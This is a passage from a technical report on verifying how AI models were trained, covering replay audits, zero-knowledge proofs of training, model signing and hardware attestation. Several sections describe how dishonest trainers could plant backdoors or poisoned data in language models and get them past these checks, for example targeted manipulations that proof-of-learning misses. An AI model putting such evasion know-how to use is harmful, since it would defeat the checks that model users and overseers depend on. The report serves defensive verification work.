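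The team tested image classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, and a language model that sorts news articles by topic. Across 15 trials with 16 providers each, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious providers, and its one error was labelling an honest provider as malicious. Jia and colleagues summarise this as identifying 99.6% of the malicious providers, but that figure is the share of all providers classified correctly. In the news test, the method correctly classified all three honest providers and both malicious ones.

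These results depend on having enough honest providers. The client needed about six for the statistical test to be right more than 95% of the time, whether there were eight providers in total or 22. With five providers, the team had to use a simpler outlier test with a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary.

The method needs at least three providers, two of them honest. With only three, there is just one honest pair, so the client has no group of similar distances to find. The team therefore gave each provider the same job five times and treated the 15 results as if they came from 15 providers. Because most of the results were honest, the method found the malicious provider, whose five models were identical.

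The method in this experiment assumes that malicious providers do not plant the same backdoor. If they collude to do so, their models will also resemble one another, and the client may mistake them for the honest providers if there are at least as many colluding providers as honest ones.

Repeating more segments improves the chance of detection but requires more computation. In one of Jia's examples, a run has 45 segments. If the client sends five of them to each of two additional providers, this adds 10 segments of work, or 22% of the original run. A backdoor confined to a single segment would have an 11% chance of being in one of the five.

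Zest works only for classifiers, so the method cannot yet check models that generate text. Jia and colleagues knew of no comparable way to measure the behaviour of such models.

### OVIG: a measured limit on rounding differences

OVIG is a system for fine-tuning existing models, and it does work with a model that writes text. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed it for clients who hire a single trainer and have a committee replay parts of the run. It compares gradients, the lists of corrections that training calculates for the weights. The procedure is as follows:

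1. Before the run, the client or someone it appoints trains the model honestly for a short time, replays this training on several kinds of GPU and records how much the gradients differ.
2. The hired trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. When the run is over, it publishes a commitment to them on a blockchain, which prevents later changes.
3. A random number that nobody could have known earlier selects the intervals to check.
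4. Each committee member replays the selected intervals. At the end of each one, it calculates the gradient for the same batch of data twice, once with its own weights and once with the trainer's.
5. The member accepts the interval if the two gradients are close enough.

Su's team decides what is close enough by ranking the differences between individual corrections from smallest to largest. It then compares the ranking with the honest replays at 23 points. If D(p) is the value below which p% of the differences lie, and B(p) is the corresponding value for the largest differences in the honest replays, the interval passes only if

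D(p) ≤ 3 × B(p)

at every point. The gradients must also pass a second version of this test, which measures each difference relative to the size of the correction. Checking many points makes it harder to hide a large change to a few weights than it would be with a single overall distance, such as the one in proof-of-learning.

The team tested four models on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The models were the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even without the factor of three, the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the factor, the highest rate was 1.1%, which occurred when the team set the boundary using one fine-tuning dataset and applied it to another.

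Su and colleagues then tried four kinds of cheating: skipping part of each batch, reusing old gradients, using less precise arithmetic than agreed, and altering the data. OVIG rejected every interval in which they cheated and none of the honest ones.

### How the older methods did

In a harder test, the cheating trainer knew how the check worked and tried to change particular predictions without breaking its rules. The table shows how often it succeeded.

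| Check | Setting | Successful manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Qwen3-4B | 86% |
| Replicate Training To Detect | Qwen3-4B, six of seven trainers honest | 64% |
| Proof-of-learning | Qwen3-4B, compared after every step | 0% |
| Proof-of-learning | Qwen3-4B, compared every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Proof-of-learning | ResNet-152, compared after every step | 60% |
| OVIG | Qwen3-4B, BERT-large and ResNet-152, every 1 to 2,000 steps | 0% |

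Each older method therefore failed in at least one setting. Replicate Training To Detect assumes that tampering noticeably changes a model's overall behaviour, but these manipulations changed only a few answers. Proof-of-learning assumes that a small distance between two sets of weights leaves no room for a targeted change. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the manipulations either. In a separate test without these checks, ResNet-152 scored 93.06% after ten successful manipulations, compared with 93.14% after honest training.

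The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because Su's team tested only the central check of each one. Proof-of-training-data, for example, also relies on replaying suspicious segments. Jia's team also had not proposed its method for text generators such as Qwen. The results are good evidence that these checks are not enough by themselves, but weaker evidence about the complete systems.

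### What OVIG costs and what it assumes

Su and colleagues estimated the storage and computing needed to check a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights. Saving those weights after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes. If a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals between saves, the whole system uses 14.3% more computing than unchecked training, excluding the honest replays that set the boundary. This figure seems low, because five members who each replay 5% of the steps together replay the equivalent of a quarter of the run. It would make sense only if replayed steps were considerably faster than the original ones.

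At this setting, the committee checks 25 of the 500 intervals, and the trainer loses its fee and a deposit if even one is rejected. The boundary therefore has to suit the particular job, because a poorly matched one that wrongly rejects 1.1% of intervals would make an honest trainer fail at least one of the 25 checks about 24% of the time, if the errors were independent.

A trainer who cheats in only one interval has a 5% chance of being caught. OVIG makes up for this with the deposit, which should be large enough that cheating does not pay on average. Su's formula for the minimum deposit is

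(S + (1 − p)V) / (p − f) − R,

where S is what the trainer saves by cheating, V is any other benefit from it, p is the chance of detection, f is the chance that an honest trainer fails, and R is the fee. With p = 5% and the value of 0.5% that Su's team uses for f, each dollar of V adds about 21 dollars to the deposit. In the team's own example, $493 was enough. But a trainer who plants a backdoor for a foreign government might gain millions, or might not care about money at all, and the system assumes that everyone involved does.

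The committee approach assumes that most members, and whoever set the boundary, are honest, whereas in Verde one honest trainer can prove a whole group wrong. Committee members must also be able to see the training data and weights for the intervals they check.

Su and colleagues claim to detect deviations only if they are visible in the gradients. Smaller changes would pass undetected, and the tests show only that such changes were too weak to alter the predictions they targeted. The system does not cover direct tampering with the optimiser's state. The largest test of the boundary trained about 1 billion weights, so the boundary may need to be different for a much larger model or a full pre-training run.

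### Choosing which intervals to check

An auditor could save work by replaying the intervals that look unusual. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and seals these reports and its checkpoints before the auditor chooses what to replay. The auditor then draws some steps at random from those with the most unusual reports, and others from the rest of the run. Sampling the rest of the run guards against forgeries like those that exploited proof-of-learning's focus on large changes.

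How well this works depends on the kind of cheating. In tests on models with 7 billion weights, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped steps. In all these tests, the team decided how many steps to replay based on where it knew it had tampered. A real auditor would not have that information.

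Xia and colleagues also matched 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, so fine-tuning can be replayed exactly at a larger scale than Arun's team tested. Unlike RepOps, however, Xia's system isn't designed to reproduce results across different types of GPU.

### Are the trainers really independent?

All these systems can fail if the parties they compare collude or share a fault. The experiments provide little evidence about how likely this is, because a single research team controlled all the parties in each experiment, including the 16 "cloud providers" in Jia's.

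A simple calculation shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose each of k trainers has a 10% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, and there is a 2% chance that something they share corrupts them all. The chance that no trainer is honest is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^k.

This is 3.0% for two trainers, 2.1% for three and 2.0% for five. Without the shared fault, it would be 0.001% for five. After the first few trainers, removing what they have in common therefore helps more than hiring another one.

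Trainers that do not trust each other may still share facilities, hardware and software. Arun and colleagues warn that different companies may rent space in the same data centre. Most large training runs use NVIDIA's GPUs, so several trainers could have the same hardware Trojan. Using AMD's chips would help against a flaw in NVIDIA's design, but TSMC makes advanced GPUs for both companies. Most trainers also use the same frameworks, such as PyTorch.

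Exact comparison can make the software problem worse, because Verde's trainers all use RepOps and would share any hidden flaw in it. OVIG lets trainers and committee members use different GPUs with the software that normally comes with them, but it has to tolerate small differences in their results. A second library, written independently to the same exact rules, could in principle let trainers use different software and still get identical results.

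RepOps lets trainers use different kinds of chip. In an early check of its repeatability, Donaghy and colleagues completed the OPEN-1B run on their own cluster in seven segments. After each restart, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This is a useful test of the software, but the same company ran both the original and the repeated steps.

Financial incentives can discourage collusion to some extent. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes contracts for a client who gives the same job to two cloud providers, which would make it profitable for one provider to betray a secret agreement with the other. An earlier scheme it describes fines a provider that cheats and pays a bounty to the honest one. Such contracts work best when the providers only want to save computing costs. They are less likely to work if one owner controls both providers, or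 if planting a backdoor in the model is worth more to them than the bounty.

### Frontier runs and secret data

For the largest models, it may be hard to find even a second trainer, because repeating a frontier training run would take a cluster of similar size for weeks or months. There appears to be no published count of the organisations that could do this. Replaying a small sample of the run takes much less computing, though the auditor still needs enough GPUs to hold the model and run one training step.

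The few companies with large enough clusters are mostly competitors, which could make them good checkers. Canetti and colleagues note that refereed methods often seem to work even when neither side is inherently honest, as long as their interests are opposed. A rival would want to expose a false claim, and under Verde it couldn't succeed with a false accusation, because the referee would recompute the disputed operation.

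A developer is unlikely to give a rival its training data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets, and every additional trainer would be another possible leak. In the outsourcing arrangements that Arun, Jia and Su studied, the client specifies the job and supplies the data. A frontier developer, however, usually trains its own models on its own data, while the public or a government wants the check, so the developer would have to share its secrets with a second trainer. Canetti and colleagues point out that known forms of refereed delegation need a fully specified, deterministic computation and inputs that the verifier can read in full.

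Their own method relaxes this requirement, but for a different problem. Two competing parties can help a verifier decide which of two models is more accurate, even if the verifier cannot inspect either model and looks up the true answer to only one question itself. In the general case, the parties may need an impractical amount of computing. The method also does not establish provenance, because the more accurate model may still have come from undeclared data.

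A developer could instead let one auditor replay selected training steps on the developer's premises. This limits how many people see the data but makes the auditor much less independent, since it might have to use the developer's chips and software. Outsiders would also have to trust the auditor not to collude with the developer, and Xia and colleagues exclude such collusion from their analysis.

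## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer that will not show its data to a second trainer could instead prove mathematically that it trained the model as declared. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the result of a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer produces the proof and the verifier checks it, usually within seconds. Checking the proof takes much less work than doing the computation, as with Wahby's slow chip that checks a fast one. But producing the proof takes much more work than the computation itself, which has so far ruled out proofs of whole training runs for large models.

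### Turning a training step into equations

The trainer commits to the weights and the batch of data, and later to the new weights. It must then prove that it knows data and weights that match these commitments, and that the declared training step turns the old weights into the new ones.

The proof uses numbers from a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p. Results of p or more wrap around, so if p were 7, then 5 + 4 would equal 2. Every operation in the training step becomes one or more equations, called constraints, in this field.

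Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called sumcheck to prove such sums. Suppose the trainer has built a polynomial f from the committed matrices and claims that the values of f, over every combination of 0s and 1s for its n variables, add up to v.

1. The trainer leaves the first variable open, adds up f over all the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable.
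2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v and replies with a random number r₁.
3. The trainer sets the first variable to r₁ and repeats the process with the second variable. The verifier now checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁).
4. After n rounds, every variable has a random value. The verifier only needs the value of f at that one point, and the trainer proves it from the commitments.

Checking a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A trainer who starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial in some round, and two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. The field Liao uses has about 2^254 elements, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the false one. Commitments that hide their contents keep the matrices secret. The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the trainer can derive each "random" number by hashing everything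 it has committed to so far.

Some operations are not sums of products. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, dealt with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input z, the trainer commits to its absolute value a and a sign b, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. It then proves that

z = a(2b − 1) and ReLU(z) = ab.

For more complicated functions, Liao's team uses public tables that list every allowed input with its correct output. The trainer proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without showing which one. Let u₁ to u_D be the pairs it used, each packed into a single number, and t₁ to t_N the entries in the table. If entry t_j occurs m_j times among the pairs, then

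1/(β + u₁) + … + 1/(β + u_D) = m₁/(β + t₁) + … + m_N/(β + t_N)

for a random number β. If even one pair is missing from the table, the two sides will differ for almost every β. Each table has 65,536 entries. This is too few for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the program splits each softmax input into five parts and looks them up separately.

### Exact arithmetic changes the computation

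Floating-point rounding takes many constraints to describe, so most systems use fixed-point numbers. They multiply every number by a fixed power of two and round the result to a whole number. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) normally keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so 0.1 becomes 1,638/16,384, or about 0.09998.

Fixed-point sums are exact, so their order does not matter. But a proof that uses fixed-point arithmetic covers a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally runs. Over many steps, the weights in the proof would drift away from those on the GPU.

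A trainer could avoid the mismatch by releasing the fixed-point model, though its quality would be somewhat lower. In Akgül's tests, perplexity was 2.2% to 3.0% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. If the trainer releases the GPU's weights instead, the proof is about a model that nobody uses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for proofs about a finished model's output, but not for proofs of training.

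Akgül's system also accepts updates within a stated tolerance, to allow for rounding and its approximation of softmax. As in proof-of-learning, a dishonest trainer could choose any update within that tolerance.

### From small networks to single steps of large ones

In 2023, Sun's team could prove a training step in under a second for an image classifier with eight layers, about 10 million weights and batches of 64 images. Their program stacked similar matrices from different layers and steps so that it could prove them together. It could prove the layers and steps in any order because the trainer had already committed to the values that connect them.

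The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took 22 minutes to prove each training step for another network of about that size, but it combines each new proof with the earlier ones, so a single short proof covers the whole run up to that point.

Liao's team handled models a thousand times larger by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It proved single training steps, each on one example, for six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Akgül's team also used LoRA.

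| System | Training | Time to prove one step | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA, models of 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA | 17 to 31 seconds | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.2 seconds |

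Liao's team timed an ordinary training step of the smallest model at 0.89 seconds. Proving that step took about 140 times as long, or about 310 times as long including the commitments.

Akgül's system appears much faster, but the result calls for caution. The review of proof costs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size of the system's base model as not reported. Akgül's formula for the number of constraints also has no term for the unchanged weights, although the corrections to the added weights depend on them. Even at the reported speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days. Combining the 10,000 proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

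In this system, the trainer's Merkle tree records the source, licence and preprocessing of every example, and the proof can show that a run stayed within a quota, such as a maximum share of medical texts. The proof can also hide which examples went into each batch, which added 6.4% to the proving time. As with replay, somebody still has to check that these labels are true.

Pre-training is harder to prove than LoRA fine-tuning because every weight changes at every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving a run step by step takes work proportional to the number of steps. Xia's review describes a system called zkLLMPoT that avoids this by proving only that a committed checkpoint achieves a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The work needed does not depend on the length of the run. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the covered operations for one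 512-token input took 131 seconds. The proof does not show which data or process produced the model.

### A design based on sampling

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the pre-training of models with hundreds of billions of weights. The trainer would prove only a random sample of operations, and the proofs would cover the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. The procedure would be as follows:

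1. **Commit to the inputs.** Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash that combines the hash of a secret training specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the random seeds and the way the GPUs communicate.
2. **Prove the first step.** The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
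3. **Hash intermediate results.** In every later step, the GPUs hash six sets of values in each layer, including its input and output. The trainer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain.
4. **Observe the network.** A device that the trainer does not control hashes the data passing between servers.
5. **Choose what to check.** Once the verifier has signed the end of a section of the chain, the trainer can no longer change it. Only then does the verifier reveal which steps and values it wants to check.
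6. **Prove the sample.** The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns the chosen operations on GPUs and proves that the selected values are correct.

The trainer would produce the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, like the one that Liu and Sharma replaced with obfuscated software in Training Witnesses. The virtual machine takes the values from the rerun, checks them against the published Merkle roots, and recomputes only the values that the verifier selected, not the whole step.

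To do this in floating point, it splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits. These are all whole numbers, so field equations can enforce the rounding rules. One multiplication and one addition together take about 90 constraints.

The design's equations are written for a chip that adds products one at a time and rounds to the nearest number. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add products in groups and cut off the extra digits. An honest run on an H100 could therefore fail the check until someone writes equations for that chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU currently needs its own equations, and they list generating them automatically as an open problem.

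The verifier also has to learn something useful about a specification it cannot read. The trainer can therefore publish limits before the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Each proof would then add to a running total and show that the total is still below the limit.

### How much a sample can catch

For most matrix multiplications, the design checks 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

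0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

Errors that affect fewer entries are easier to miss. If 0.01% of the entries are wrong, the same sample misses them about 63% of the time. The paper describes its case for security below 1% as "a defense-in-depth argument, not a hard theorem". The plan is to check only 500 entries of the attention output, because each takes much more work to recompute. If 1% of those entries were wrong, the check would miss the error about 0.7% of the time.

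Checks on the amount of training can be much simpler. If a trainer secretly uses α times as much data as it declared, and the verifier inspects Q random inputs, the chance of detection is

1 − α^−Q.

Seven inspections give a 99% chance of catching a trainer who doubled the data, and 49 are enough for one who added 10%. The verifier can find extra training steps by comparing the number of steps in the published chain with the number of exchanges on the network.

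Poisoning requires far less data. If the 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly's largest model were undeclared, a verifier would need about 2.9 million inspections, by the same formula, for a 99% chance of finding one. Like replay, the proofs would not reveal poisoned documents in the declared dataset.

### The independent witness on the network

Without outside observation, every commitment would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place on the declared cluster. Large training runs constantly send data between servers, so the verifier can compare the commitments with a record of this traffic.

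Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two versions. In the stronger one, the verifier installs its own device, called a tap, which passively copies the traffic and hashes it. In the other, programmable network cards already in the servers run signed software that does the same job. The cards would be easier to introduce, but they protect less well against tampering with the software or the supply chain.

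Neither version is ready. A tap would have to hash at least 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, but the team estimates that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second. Commercial taps exist, but the design calls for an open device whose circuits others can formally verify.

Matching the traffic to the trainer's commitments is also hard. The data on a cable are often partial sums, not finished results, and their layout depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication software. Someone would have to define a fixed format and maintain it as the software changes, or persuade NVIDIA to provide one.

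### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimated overhead for the trainer is 2% to 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Most of the difference comes from proving less of the computation. The older estimate assumes the existing kind of system, which proves all of it. In the new design, the trainer prepares every step for inspection but proves only the few that the verifier selects. Within each selected step, sampling cuts the number of constraints from about 5.5 × 10^18 to 2.6 × 10^13.

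The new figure is a design estimate for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Nobody has built the complete system.

| Item | Share of a $100 million training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes an improved program |
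| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs | About 0.3% | Estimate for one possible mix of checks |

The last row covers 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, 600 checks of one or several layers, and ten of full steps at about $14,000 each. A full-step proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, assuming a proving speed that the team says may be optimistic.

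It also assumes that the GPUs process 2,048 tokens at a time. One update in a large run usually combines many such groups, and proving all of them could take much more computation.

A verifier who wants stronger evidence would need more proofs. The team thinks that checks costing $15,000 to $25,000 could be enough to verify a limit on computing. For a trainer who may cheat in any way and adapt to the checks, it considers 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs, at a cost of $7 million to $14 million. Verifying claims about the content of the data would be closer to this second case. The proofs alone could then cost as much as the rest of the system.

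### What the design leaves out

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only pre-training. It has four main gaps:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token to a few of many specialised parts, so the operations in a step depend on the data. The trainer would also have to commit to these choices and prove them. Two of the three frontier models that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give as examples, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are of this kind.
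- **Reinforcement learning.** As in Choi's scheme, the trainer cannot commit beforehand to text that the model writes during the run. It would have to prove how the model generated this text, and if another model graded the answers, it would need a record of that model's training too.
- **Several data centres.** Different organisations may control the connections between sites, and the verifier would have to combine observations from all of them.
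- **Traffic inside a server.** The tap records only data that travel between servers. GPUs in the same server exchange data over a separate connection, NVLink, which has no outside witness in this design.

The team lists 13 open problems and considers three critical: a faster deterministic version of attention, the fixed format for network traffic, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. The proof is the riskiest of the three, and nobody has shown one for a complete language model. The first goal is a proof for a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The team says that failure at that size would force a redesign.

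Hardware faults are another open problem. The team expects a run of this size to have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors. If one falls in the sample, an honest trainer cannot prove that the recorded value is correct. If the verifier excuses such failures, a dishonest trainer could disguise tampering as a fault.

The target is a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, which depends on several research communities making progress at the same time. The team expects specialised verification chips to take six to ten years. Its design needs less new hardware, but the verifier would still depend on network devices that nobody has yet built or approved for this purpose.

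### Where the proving time goes

Xia's review combines published results with new measurements of six proving systems. It gives four reasons why proofs take so much longer than the computations they cover.

The first is that AI chips are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. A GPU has to build each large multiplication from several smaller ones, and until recently proving programs did not use its Tensor Cores.

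Proofs also need a lot of memory because they account for every intermediate value. In Liao's system, one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. In Xia's tests, a 13-billion-weight model was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

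Committing to all these values takes time too. In one published test, committing to 268 million numbers (only 1.1 gigabytes of data) and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor. Finally, if the values do not fit in the GPU's memory, the program has to move them out and reload them later.

Xia and colleagues found that no single operation dominates in every system. In LoRA fine-tuning, the time spent on proofs about the unchanged weights stayed almost constant as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increased. Reusing commitments to the unchanged weights would therefore help most with short inputs, and much less in pre-training, where all the weights change.

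A chip that accelerates only one operation has a limited effect on total proving time. If an operation takes 60% of the proving time and a chip makes it ten times faster, the whole proof becomes only about 2.2 times faster, and the other operations take most of the remaining time. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware accelerators. Their developers had tested only three of them on machine learning, all with image networks.

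The review recommends combining different kinds of hardware. GPUs and custom chips suit the elliptic-curve calculations used in many commitments. Chips that process a continuous stream of data suit hashing, and network cards could compute commitments as data pass through them.

Software is improving as well. In 2024, a system named zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100, a rate at which 2,048 tokens would take about 39 seconds. The comparison is rough because the hardware and tasks differ, and neither system produces proofs of training.

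Faster proofs would let a verifier check more of a run under Peigné-Lefebvre's design, but they would barely reduce the 2% to 10% overhead, because most of that comes from deterministic training. Training with 8-bit integers and adding them exactly could help with both. The order of addition would no longer matter, and a verifier could use Freivalds's quick test for matrix products instead of checking thousands of separate entries. Current GPUs support this format, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose developer has used it for all of pre-training.

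## Signed records and attested hardware

Nobody can yet produce a mathematical proof of a large training run, but two kinds of evidence that are easier to produce are already in commercial use. In a signed record, a person or company vouches for a model or an account of how they made it. In attestation, hardware signs a statement about which software and settings it is running.

### How model signing works

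A publisher makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a signature format for AI models on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Publishers can use their own long-term keys or a public signing service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, signing works as follows:

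1. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights and the settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It generates a new pair of keys.
3. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to the new public key and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the whole manifest. The publisher no longer needs the private key, so there is nothing for a thief to steal later.
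5. The program sends the signature to a public log. The log is a Merkle tree, so it can return a short proof that it contains the entry.
6. A user who downloads the model hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log's proof.

Hashing takes most of the time needed to sign a model. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues took 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 terabytes of files for Llama 3.1 405B, and less than a second more to sign them.

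The log protects users against a hub that gives one of them a different file from everyone else. It also lets a publisher notice signatures it did not make, for instance after someone steals its account. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it publishes in the new format.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they have not changed since. It is not evidence of how the publisher trained the model or what the model does. A trainer can sign a backdoored model, just as a maintainer signed the malicious release of xz Utils.

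### Signed accounts of the training process

Other standards record how a file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) does this for ordinary software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the system that ran the build and includes the build's instructions, settings and environment, and a hash of everything the build depended on. An AI bill of materials is a similar record for a model that lists its datasets and any earlier models it builds on.

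*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes how signed records could cover a training run. The trainer would list the datasets, code, software libraries, settings and type of chip, mostly by version or hash, along with the start and end times. It would sign this list together with the hash of the finished model, so that nobody could attach the list to a different model. A company that wanted to use the model could automatically admit it, block it or set it aside for review based on the record. The paper includes a test plan but no results, and Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge that such checks may miss a subtle backdoor.

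Few AI developers work this way yet. In an October 2026 conference talk, Dell researchers Sun and Evans (2026) said that AI models were still outside SLSA and similar frameworks. They combined existing tools into a training pipeline that detects unverified or out-of-order stages. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes the model-signing project's plan to connect signatures with SLSA records and bills of materials, so that a company could look up which datasets a model was trained on, or which models were trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

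Even a complete record is only as reliable as whoever writes it. With ordinary software, a separate build service can write and sign the record. A frontier developer usually runs its own training, so it would be signing a record of its own work, and it could leave out a dataset or make an honest mistake. Signing would not have corrected the published record that Tang and colleagues found to be wrong about some models' starting weights.

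A signed record is useful to a verifier because the trainer cannot easily change it after being questioned. If the record proves false, the signature makes it hard for the trainer to deny having made it.

### How many public models have usable records

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset in the designated field, and 29.6% listed a base model. Nobody had verified these entries. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's own signing feature. Those studies predate the OpenSSF format, so the share may have changed.

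In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) applied a stricter test to popular models in GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. Most people who use these models run a quantised copy, in which somebody, often a third party, has rounded the developer's original weights to fewer digits to save memory. Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could recreate the quantised file bit for bit from the recorded inputs, much as Debian's rebuilders do with software packages.

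A survey in August 2026 examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, two of which contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information. The format has no field for the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic settings, all of which can change the result, and the model cards did not make up for this. Only 19 cards gave the version of the quantisation software.

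Liu and Tsai studied four of the collections more closely. The model cards did not include enough information to recreate any of the standard 4-bit files. But after Liu and Tsai worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, how precisely each part had been rounded, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. Better records could therefore solve most of the problem, at least for recent files.

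Until then, a developer's signature on the original weights does not protect someone who runs a quantised copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it too, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest person could also produce a valid signature for a backdoored file. An exact match would show that the copy came from the original weights, but not that those weights were harmless.

### How a chip attests to its software

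Attestation lets a verifier rely on a chip instead of the trainer's word. It normally goes together with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change, even with control of the operating system. The process has four steps:

1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacture, the chip maker fixes a private signing key in the silicon. Software cannot read it. The maker also vouches for the matching public key, so that others can recognise a genuine chip.
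2. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, beginning with the firmware. These hashes are called measurements.
3. **A signed report.** The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and its security settings.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it can send secrets to the protected environment, such as the key to an encrypted dataset.

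The verifier has to know which values to expect. The chip maker publishes them for its own firmware. For the training program, the verifier would have to read the source code and build it independently, because a matching hash of an unknown program confirms that it ran without revealing what it does. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 84% of respondents reported problems with validating attestation.

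Attestation most directly supports the claim about code, and it also shows that a genuine chip of a certain type ran that code. It covers the data and the weights only if the attested program itself hashes them and includes the hashes in a signed result. It provides no evidence about a second cluster the trainer has not declared. The check usually happens once, at the start, so the verifier has to assume that nobody exploits a flaw in the attested software later in the run.

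### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA calls its version of this technology confidential computing and introduced it with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. It also requires an Intel or AMD processor that can protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks signed reports from both chips against known good values.

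The threats in scope for *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) include software attacks, attempts to restore old firmware, the replay of old messages and "basic physical attacks". Sophisticated physical attacks and attempts to stop the machine from working are out of scope.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, still allows at most eight GPUs in one protected environment but encrypts the traffic between them. Rubin, the third generation, raises the limit to 72.

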